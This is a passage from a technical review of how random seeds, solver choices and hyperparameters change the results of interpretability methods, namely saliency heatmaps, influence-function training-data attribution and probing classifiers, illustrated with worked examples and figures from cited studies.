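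The SmoothGrad result can be reconciled with the observation that little changes beyond 50 copies, because maps that look alike can still differ clearly in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The random error at 50 copies is four times as large as at 800. More copies also made the maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks look more alike. Changing σ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 also altered the maps considerably. Since σ is an objective setting, more copies wouldn't remove that difference.

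Bansal and colleagues explained the effect of patch width with pictures of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps because they covered too little of the ball to affect the classification. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted region grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. A user who doesn't know the size of the relevant object in advance can't choose a patch to match it.

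According to the study's main text, changing the patch width by one pixel gives localization scores a standard deviation of about 10 percent of their mean, the figure given earlier. However, the supplementary table lists standard deviations of 0.093 on a mean of 0.352 for GoogLeNet and 0.118 on a mean of 0.465 for ResNet-50, which are about 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the mean. One likely reason a single pixel matters so much is that localization tests often draw a box around the brightest part of the map and count it as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true box, so a tiny shift can turn a success into a failure.

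Bansal and colleagues initialized the learned mask randomly instead of with a circle, because the circle favors objects in the center of the image. They also varied the blur radius and the number of steps. A larger radius made the masks noisier and sparser for the ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more compact for the adversarially trained version. A user comparing the two networks could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the radius.

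Running the search for more steps did not always make the map more stable. For one photograph of a studio couch, the search on the adversarially trained network settled within about ten steps. On the ordinary network, the mask looked stable at step 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The default of 300 steps falls among these fluctuations, so a slightly longer or shorter search could give a noticeably different map.

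Adversarial training made the gradient-based methods much more stable, probably because it makes the network's output change more smoothly with the pixels. It did not consistently help LIME or the sliding patch, which change whole regions at once. It reduced accuracy from 69 to 51 percent for GoogLeNet and from 76 to 56 percent for ResNet-50.

The study's main limitation today is that it covered only convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. It also used images that four networks all classified correctly. These are probably easier than average, while users often want explanations for difficult images, so the maps may have looked more stable than they would be in practice.

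### Why averages hide changes in individual maps

Bansal and colleagues also compared how much different settings affect a method's average benchmark score. For each value of a setting, they averaged the Insertion scores over all 1,735 images, then measured the spread of these averages. For the learned mask, varying the number of steps produced a spread 74 times as large as varying the seed did, and varying the blur radius produced one 16.6 times as large. For LIME, varying the number of superpixels produced a spread 130.5 times as large as varying the seed did.

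The seed can greatly change the scores of individual images even when the average score is the same across seeds. For example, if seed A gives Insertion scores of 0.8 and 0.4 for two images, and seed B gives 0.4 and 0.8, both seeds average 0.6, although each image's score changed by 0.4.

The same cancellation happens on a larger scale in the study. For learned masks on ResNet-50, the Insertion score of a single image varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.056. If these variations are independent from image to image, averaging over 1,735 images divides the standard deviation by √1,735, or about 42, to give 0.0013. Changing the number of steps can shift the scores of nearly all images in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel such a shift. For example, ten steps leave most masks unfinished.

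The ratio of 74 therefore compares a shared shift with noise that has mostly averaged out. It also depends on the range of values tested, which was 10 to 450 for the number of steps. Researchers ranking methods can safely ignore a variation of 0.0013, but a doctor reading one patient's map gets the full variation, which a small error bar in a benchmark table doesn't show.

### Making LIME repeatable

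LIME depends on the seed partly because of how it samples. *GLIME* (2023) points out that LIME shows or hides each superpixel with equal probability, so most samples hide about half of the image. With 20 superpixels, the chance that a sample hides at most one is (1 + 20)/2²⁰, or about 0.00002. But the weight π is large only for samples close to the original. If π = exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden superpixels and σ = 0.5, a sample with one hidden superpixel has weight 0.018, and a sample with ten has weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

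Nearly all samples then get almost no weight, so the result depends on the penalty and the few samples that happen to fall near the original image. *GLIME* draws its samples near the original image and needs far fewer of them. *S-LIME* (2021) keeps the original approach but uses a statistical test to decide when it has enough samples to select features consistently.

Both approaches treat the seed as a solver setting whose influence should shrink with more or better samples. *ITL-LIME* (2025) measured how well this works on tabular data, where the features are columns rather than superpixels. For one dataset and model, the sets of features selected in repeated runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 with standard LIME and 0.97 with S-LIME. The paper's own method and the older D-LIME both reached 1. These two use real examples instead of random ones, which removes most or all of the randomness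 but requires enough suitable examples near the one being explained. Their perfect agreement is not a great achievement, since fixing the seed of standard LIME would produce it too.

Standard LIME can also look quite stable on images. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), its average rank agreement across ten runs on each of 100 images was 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two variants that fill hidden superpixels with realistic image content instead of a plain color scored 0.852 and 0.723. The way of hiding a superpixel, which is an objective setting, can therefore affect how much the ranking depends on the seed. All three figures cover only the ten superpixels with the largest average scores, which are probably easier to rank consistently than the rest.

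These runs all used the same superpixels, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) also keeps them fixed in its definition of consistency. Fixing the superpixels is the right way to isolate the effect of sampling, but a different segmentation can change the explanation even when every seed gives the same result. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), users often can't tell which part of the procedure caused an unstable result. Changing the seed with the superpixels fixed, and then changing the superpixels with the seed fixed, would separate the effects of sampling and segmentation.

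### Masks with a fixed area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, addressed the arbitrary exchange rate between area and probability. They objected that a network's response, the size of a mask and its smoothness have no common unit, so masks made with different penalty weights are hard to compare. Their method asks for the best mask of a given area:

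m_a = the smooth mask that covers a fraction a of the image and maximizes f(the image with everything else blurred).

In this formula, a mask value of 1 means that a pixel stays visible. To enforce the area, the program sorts all mask values and penalizes their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the fraction of ones equals the target area. For a mask with the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 and a target area of one half, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and the list is 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22.

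This penalty also has a weight, but the user doesn't have to balance it against anything. Fong and colleagues made it as large as the computer could handle, so that the mask meets the area target almost exactly, and expected its precise value to have little effect. They kept each mask smooth by building it from smooth, overlapping disks. The user can compute masks for several areas and pick the smallest one that keeps the network's score above a threshold.

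Saying that a mask shows "the 10 percent of the pixels that are enough to keep the score" is much clearer than saying it was obtained with λ₁ = 0.0001. Fong and colleagues' method still involves several choices, although they describe it as removing all tunable hyperparameters from the optimization problem. Their experiments used six mask areas between 5 and 80 percent, a threshold equal to the original score, a fixed maximum blur and 1,600 steps of SGD.

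The search is also still non-convex, so its result can depend on the starting mask. It always started with every pixel visible, so repeated runs would probably agree even if other starting masks gave different results. If the search misses the best mask that keeps 5 percent of the image, the user may wrongly conclude that the network needs 10 percent. Running the search from several random masks would test whether the starting mask matters.

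### Heatmaps that settle with more steps

A recent method, FAME, gives a more encouraging result on the number of steps. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, change the image itself to lower the class score. Each step is

x ← x − η∇f(x) / max|∇f(x)|,

so the pixel value with the largest gradient changes by exactly η, and all others change by less. The heatmap is the total change at each pixel, blurred and rescaled so that its maximum is 1. By default, η is 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, and the search runs for 500 steps.

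After one step, the maps were coarse and often failed to locate the object. They became sharper with more steps and stabilized between about 75 and 200. Beyond 300, further steps mostly highlighted more of the background. At 100 steps, a smaller η gave smoother but weaker maps, and a very large η sometimes added background noise without changing the main regions.

Zhang and Günther judged these maps by eye. Part of the stability may come from how FAME builds them. The map is a running total, so the 101st step can change it only slightly, even if the gradient has moved to a different part of the image. With the learned mask, however, a single step can undo earlier ones.

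The objective also contains no penalty for changing the image, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far the search goes. At the default η, 100 steps can change a pixel by at most 100 brightness levels. The number of steps is therefore an objective setting, as it was for activation maximization, and so is the final blur. In a test on one face, little blurring left a grainy map centered on the nose and mouth, while heavy blurring highlighted almost the whole face.

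### Speech and language models

There is less evidence on how random sampling affects heatmaps for language models. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports ten repeated runs on three models, each with 64 altered versions of a prompt. The scores for each word were almost identical across runs for GPT-3.5 and varied more for Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1. But the test used only one six-word prompt, and its results combine the method's randomness with that of the models' answers.

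*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) varies the seed and the settings for generating text, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. These changes altered the proposed method's quality scores by less than 1 percent. As in the SAM study, the scores of individual words could still have changed.

A study of speech recordings, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, is more informative about the size of the pieces that a method hides. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine copies of the transformer wav2vec2 for each of three tasks: identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the intent of a spoken command. The copies for each task differed only in their training seed, and their average accuracy was at least 99 percent on every task. For each recording, they compared the top 20 percent of attribution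 scores between copies. Random scores would overlap by about 20 percent.

Most methods overlapped by less than 60 percent, and LIME was often barely better than chance when it hid 10-millisecond pieces. A three-second recording has 300 such pieces but perhaps only ten words, so LIME has to estimate far more scores from its samples. Adding up the scores within each word afterwards did not help much. Hiding whole words instead led to much better agreement on spoken commands, where one or two words usually determine the answer.

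The experiment varied the model's seed but not the attribution method's, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the copies. Two copies can recognize a speaker equally well from different parts of a recording, and accurate heatmaps should then differ. This might explain why Shen and colleagues found no attribution method that was consistently reliable for speaker or gender identification, even when they hid whole words. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the method, they would also have to repeat each attribution several times on the same copy.

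## Do scores for influential training examples depend on the solver?

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a particular model output. A positive score means the output would have been weaker without the example. The direct test is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, use the trained model to estimate the effect without retraining.

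Suppose training has minimized the average loss over n examples. Deleting an example z removes its share of the loss, so the best parameters move a little, by approximately H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For a model output f on a test example z′, the score of z is

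τ(z′, z) = −∇f(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

and τ/n estimates how far f would fall without z. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is the value that minimizes the average of ½(θ − x)², for which H is 1. If someone deletes the 6, the formula predicts that the mean moves from 3 to 2.25. It really moves to 2, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Damping, solvers and other settings

The image classifier ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so its Hessian H has about 120 trillion entries. Researchers therefore never invert H directly, and instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient. Even an exact inverse would cause problems, because multiplying by it divides the gradient along each direction by the curvature in that direction. The result is very large where the loss is nearly flat and undefined where it is completely flat. Researchers usually address this with damping, which replaces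 H with H + λI and so adds λ to every curvature.

Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and the test gradient is (1, 0.03). Training on example A moves the parameters by (1, 0), and training on example B moves them by (0, 0.1).

| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

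Example B is more influential than example A with weak damping but less influential with strong damping. All eight scores are exact, so a better solver wouldn't remove this reversal.

The solver adds settings of its own. A common one, LiSSA, repeats the step

u ← u − η[(H + λI)u − g],

where g is the gradient to be multiplied and each step estimates H from a small batch of examples. This is gradient descent on a convex objective, so the answer is unique, but the search can be very slow in flat directions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after J steps adds roughly 1/(ηJ) to the damping, much as early stopping acts as a penalty in regression. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, a user who asked for a damping of 0.001 gets about 1.

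In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) calculated LiSSA's step size, batch size and number of steps from estimates of the largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures, instead of choosing them by trial and error. For a damping of 5, they recommend at least 200 steps for ResNet-50 and 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B. The required number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping, so Mistral would need about 10 million steps at a damping of 0.001. They also found that LiSSA may fail to converge if the batches are too small, even with a suitable step size.

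Other methods avoid iteration. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes a simple structure within it, which makes the inverse quick to compute but leaves an error that more computing can't remove. TRAK and LoGra compress each gradient to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the user must choose how many (the projection dimension). TracIn leaves out the Hessian and adds up gradient products over several checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. The other methods usually use one checkpoint, which the user also has to choose.

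### Testing the scores by retraining

Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and train a new model on each. The attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the real outputs. If the predictions for four subsets are 4, 2, 1 and −1 and the retrained models give 2.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.4, the predictions put the second and third subsets in the wrong order and the LDS is 0.8.

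Tuning an ordinary classifier on held-out data takes little compute, but an LDS requires training many models. Because two models trained on the same subset can differ by chance, researchers often train several per subset and average the results. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained about 5,000 models for each version of a tiny network that reads 8 × 8 images of digits. The same retrained models can be used to test every damping value, so trying more values doesn't require more retraining. But people use influence functions because retraining takes too much compute, and for a large language model even one LDS is infeasible.

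### What a large sweep found

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, carried out the first large-scale study of these settings. They tested TracIn, TRAK, LoGra and three versions of the influence function. One version explicitly inverts the Hessian for the last layer only, and the other two use iterative solvers, LiSSA and conjugate gradient. The experiments used a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-9 on two classes of photographs (CIFAR-2), and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They varied one or two settings at a time, kept the rest at the defaults from the original papers, and computed each LDS from 50 retrained models.

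Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For the conjugate-gradient version, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The default for this version is already 0.01, but it is 0.001 for the LiSSA version and 0.00001 for the explicit one. Someone who switches solver and accepts the new default therefore also changes the damping, by a factor of up to 1,000, even though all three are versions of one formula.

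The best settings did not carry over between tasks. The checkpoint after five passes through the data gave the best scores for the digit network but poor ones for ResNet-9. Longer training sometimes lowered the LDS, which is surprising because the formula assumes a fully trained model. Wang, Deng and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The best number of dimensions also depended on the damping. TRAK's developers had noticed that keeping more dimensions could make the scores worse, even though it preserves more of each gradient. In the sweep, this was due to the damping, which is zero by default in TRAK. With 8,192 dimensions and little damping, TRAK did badly, but with well-chosen damping the larger dimension gave the better LDS. A likely reason is that TRAK inverts a matrix built from one gradient per training example, so with 5,000 examples and 8,192 dimensions, at least 3,192 directions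 would have no curvature. A researcher who tuned the dimension before the damping could therefore choose too small a dimension.

The study measured the quality of the scores, not how much the list of influential examples changed. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how stable the rankings were across seeds and checkpoints, for models that learn from synthetic tables. Stability was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Adding up the scores of all training tasks that came from the same generating mechanism raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. This modest gain fits the idea that near-duplicates easily swap places in the ranking while their combined influence stays about the same.

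### Choosing the damping without retraining

Wang, Deng and colleagues also proposed a way to choose λ from the trained model alone. They replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix F, the average over training examples of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. With g for the gradient of the test output, they define

t_k = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg and ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃).

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the damping is so strong that the method divides every direction by nearly the same number, which effectively ignores the curvature. It is low when flat directions get far larger weights than steep ones. The rule averages ξ over some test examples for each candidate λ and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5. In the example with A and B, ξ is 0.07, 0.11, 0.77 and 1.00 for the four damping values, so the rule would choose λ = 0.01 and rank A first.

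The justification starts from a smoother version of the LDS, which uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over all possible subsets. Wang, Deng and colleagues proved that this version still rises with λ as long as ξ is below a second quantity. Computing that quantity requires retraining, so they replaced it with the constant 0.5, which worked in their experiments. They also assume that the LDS has a single peak as λ grows. Their proof that it rises at first assumes, among other things, that test examples resemble the training data. They acknowledge that the proof's technical assumptions don't always strictly hold.

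They tried the rule in six setups: logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, each with two choices of projection, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and a transformer that generates piano music. For both TRAK and the Fisher-based influence function, the chosen λ generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. A simpler rule sets λ to a fixed percentile of the curvatures, but no single percentile worked in every setup.

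The threshold of 0.5 was tested only on the setups used to choose it. That would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters less here because ξ rises steeply around 0.5, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. The rule covers only the damping, and none of the six setups used a large language model.

### Are influence functions fragile?

Before this sweep, researchers had argued for years about whether influence functions work for neural networks at all. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining after deleting a single training example. One of their networks, an iris flower classifier, was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Its estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with retraining when it was trained with weight decay (an L2 penalty), but only 0.51 without it.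 The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 units to 50, and was lower in deeper networks.

Poor solver settings can't explain these results, because the correlations were low even with the exact Hessian, and an approximate solver was only slightly worse. Chance may explain some of them. The iris dataset has 150 flowers and the comparison used the top 16.6 percent of the training examples, so each correlation is computed from at most 25 points. With so few points, the correlation between two unrelated rankings is typically about 0.2 above or below zero.

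Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. But on larger networks and image datasets, the correlations were as poor as Basu and colleagues had reported. Epifano and colleagues attributed this to the retraining, which started from the trained weights. In a larger network, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. If so, the "true" effect of a deletion includes a move to another solution that has little to do with the deleted example.

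Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Retraining from a fresh start can reach a different solution than continuing from the trained weights. Damping holds the parameters near their old values, which retraining doesn't do. If the original training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished learning. The other two parts are approximation errors, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and one from the inexact solver. In every neural network they tested, these two errors were smaller than the other three parts.

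They then defined a quantity that the formula should approximate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the θ that minimizes

average D(θ, θˢ) − L(z, θ)/n + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained weights and D measures how far the predictions on the training data have drifted from the trained model's. In other words, the model unlearns z while changing as little else as possible. For MNIST, they report these Spearman correlations with the influence estimates:

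| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity and are not fragile. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this view for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF instead of retraining as its reference. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, provide cleaner evidence from a convex model, where they could compute the reference answers accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of a single gradient step on each gave almost no correlation with ranking them by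 the effect of fully re-optimizing after a tiny change in each example's weight, although neither ranking was wrong.

But comparing influence estimates with the PBRF cannot determine which damping to use, because λ is part of the PBRF's definition. The estimates could match it closely at both λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 while ranking A and B in opposite orders. Damping is therefore a setting of the objective, and choosing it requires an outside standard such as the LDS.

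By that standard, the solver matters more than the five-part analysis suggests. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's steps in flat directions. For ResNet-9, with scores averaged over several trained models, this gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone. With plain LiSSA, the LDS was very sensitive to the step size, and the best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four tasks, whereas the version with EK-FAC used 0.01 for all four. Hong and colleagues also found that closer approximations of the Hessian gave a higher LDS, although they did not vary the cutoff below which they discarded small curvatures.

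These results are compatible with those of Bae and colleagues, who measured solver error by how much it changed the outputs on the training data. Those outputs hardly change along flat directions, yet Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that flat directions contribute a lot to the LDS. The tests also differ in how much data they remove. Deleting one example has a tiny effect that the randomness of a single retraining can easily hide, while the LDS removes half the data and often averages over seeds. Most of the fragility reported for single deletions therefore probably came from comparing the formula with something it does not estimate. Settings matter much more for larger changes to the data, with up to a threefold difference in the sweep. No experiment has yet separated the two causes on the same networks with well-tuned damping.

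Averaging over seeds also changes what the scores predict. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes predicting how newly trained models would behave on average from predicting how one specific model would have behaved if trained on different data. Someone investigating a deployed model's output usually wants the second prediction. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) makes it by fixing the starting weights and data order and differentiating through the training run, which needs no inverse Hessian. But the derivative of the square root in Adam's update grows without bound near zero, so the method adds a small constant to keep it finite, and the user again has to choose a damping value.

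## Do probe results depend on how the probe was trained?

Researchers can report a trained probe's accuracy on new examples and the direction its weights give in activation space. They compare these directions between layers, remove them from the activations to see what changes, or add them to steer a model's behavior. Training settings can change the direction substantially with little effect on accuracy, because many directions classify the same examples equally well.

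### How much accuracy varies between runs

A linear probe with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so every run that converges should reach the same accuracy. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe passes the activations through one or more layers of hidden units before classifying them, and its loss is not convex even with a penalty. Training can therefore end at different solutions. Some differ only in the order of their hidden units, which doesn't affect the predictions, but others can make different predictions.

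In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained 21 types of probe to identify the role of a preposition, such as time or place, from the activations of five language models. They trained each one ten times from different starting weights and recorded the gap between its best and worst test accuracy.

| Probe | Gap between best and worst run, in points | Same gap in test examples |
|---|---|---|
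| Logistic regression | 0.22 to 0.66 | 1 to 3 |
| One hidden layer | 1.09 to 3.50 | 5 to 16 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.53 to 7.88 | 7 to 36 |

The test set had only 457 examples, so the logistic regression runs were nearly identical. The small remaining gaps probably come from incomplete convergence. Zhou and Srikumar stopped training after at most 1,000 iterations and allowed penalty weights as small as 10⁻⁷. Such small weights can leave the loss almost flat in many directions.

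The choice of probe also changed the ranking of the language models. RoBERTa-base came first with every type of probe, but RoBERTa-large and BERT-base switched order. With logistic regression, all ten runs on RoBERTa-large (77.5 to 77.9 percent) beat all ten on BERT-base (75.9 to 76.6 percent). With hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, BERT-base scored 75.5 to 78.8 percent and RoBERTa-large 73.7 to 75.7 percent.

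Zhou and Srikumar concluded that it is better not to train a classifier. Their method starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label. If it ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. On a task with 17 labels, the method produced 17 clusters for four of the models and 1,487 for RoBERTa-large. The method needs no random start, but the number of clusters can exaggerate differences between models. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97 percent of the training examples for RoBERTa-large, missing only about five of 16,860.

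Simple probes are also stable in image models, while more complex ones sometimes aren't. In *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained probes with five seeds on four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. Linear probes on either the average patch vector or the model's separate summary vector had standard deviations of at most 0.28 points on a bird dataset and a car dataset. A more complex probe, which learns an order in which to read the patches, averaged 56.7 percent on the bird dataset with a standard deviation of 7.5 points for a model called MAE, but its standard deviation was only 0.2 points for another model. A probe's sensitivity to the seed therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's design, so a probe that is stable on one model may not be stable on another.

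The linear probes' results depended far more on the choice of input than on the seed. On the bird images, probes on the summary vector scored 89.5 percent for DINOv2 and 80.8 percent for BEiT, while probes on the average patch vector scored 68.6 percent for DINOv2 and 88.3 percent for BEiT. Both measurements are stable, but they give opposite answers about which model has learned more about birds, because the choice of vector is an objective setting.

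### Control tasks

A probe can be highly accurate even if the model has not learned the property. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit classifier, its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. A large probe may also learn the task from its own training examples, in which case the result depends mostly on the probe's size and training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing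 its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For its first layer above the word vectors, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

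These probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize almost any labeling of the vocabulary, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and suitable weight decay all made the MLPs more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but did not reliably make them more selective. Stopping training early had little effect on this task.

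Two ELMo layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses that identity to guess the tag. They describe the reversal as consistent across probes, but on a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the simpler of two probes was both more accurate and slightly more selective on layer 1.

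*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language, since the best strategy is pure memorization. For example, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5 percent accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

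A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes were compared by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

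### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Even with a control task, the user must choose a probe, and Hewitt and Liang's tuned probes still gave almost the same accuracy for the two ELMo layers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. The total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe, so that a large probe can't get a low total by memorizing the labels.

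Their "online" code includes this cost indirectly. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any probe, and both sides train a probe on them. They use it to encode the next labels, up to 0.2 percent, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in ten such rounds to the end of the dataset. If K is the number of possible labels and θᵢ is the probe after round i, the total is

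L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, θᵢ),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe that needs many examples to find the pattern makes poor predictions in the early rounds, which lengthens the code. A second version, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

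| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On layer 0, which consists of word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. But the code for random tags was much longer, because the probe needed many more examples to reach that accuracy. Of ten probe architectures, eight were more accurate on random tags at this layer, but none had a shorter code for them.

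Codelength was also more stable than accuracy across five seeds. Accuracy was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 with seed 1 (97.48 vs. 97.31 percent), but lower with seed 0 (97.38 vs. 97.48 percent). Codelength was always clearly shorter for layer 1. Accuracy is likely less stable because it depends only on whether the top label is right, which it is about 97 percent of the time for both layers, whereas codelength uses every probability from several stages of training.

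Layer 1 is best by codelength, but layer 2 is best by selectivity. The code for random tags is longer than the code for real tags by 419 kbit at layer 1 and 602 kbit at layer 2, so subtracting the two codelengths gives the same ranking as selectivity. The disagreement therefore comes from what is being measured, not from how the probes were trained. Codelength alone measures how easy the tags are to learn, while selectivity measures the advantage over arbitrary labels for the same words.

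The two codes also don't always agree when layers are close. Voita and Titov tested seven tasks with another ELMo model. For recognizing names, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 (27 against 30 kbit), while the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 (26 against 27). The same happened for classifying relations between nouns. Codelength removes most of the dependence on seed and probe size, but a difference of a few percent between layers can still depend on which code is used.

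Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue against choosing any single probe size. If probes can be arbitrarily large, the most accurate one is uninformative, because a model's activations normally contain all the information in the original sentence. But when the researchers considered only simple probes, one-hot encodings (lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the word) and random encodings almost always beat the language model BERT. A one-hot encoding records only the word's identity, which is enough to guess most tags.

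They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. For linear probes, they minimize

−Σ log p(label | activation) + λ‖W‖*,

where ‖W‖* is the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix W, a measure of its size that is small when W uses few directions. Each λ gives one point on the plot. For other probes, complexity is the accuracy with which the probe can fit shuffled labels in its own training set. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity.

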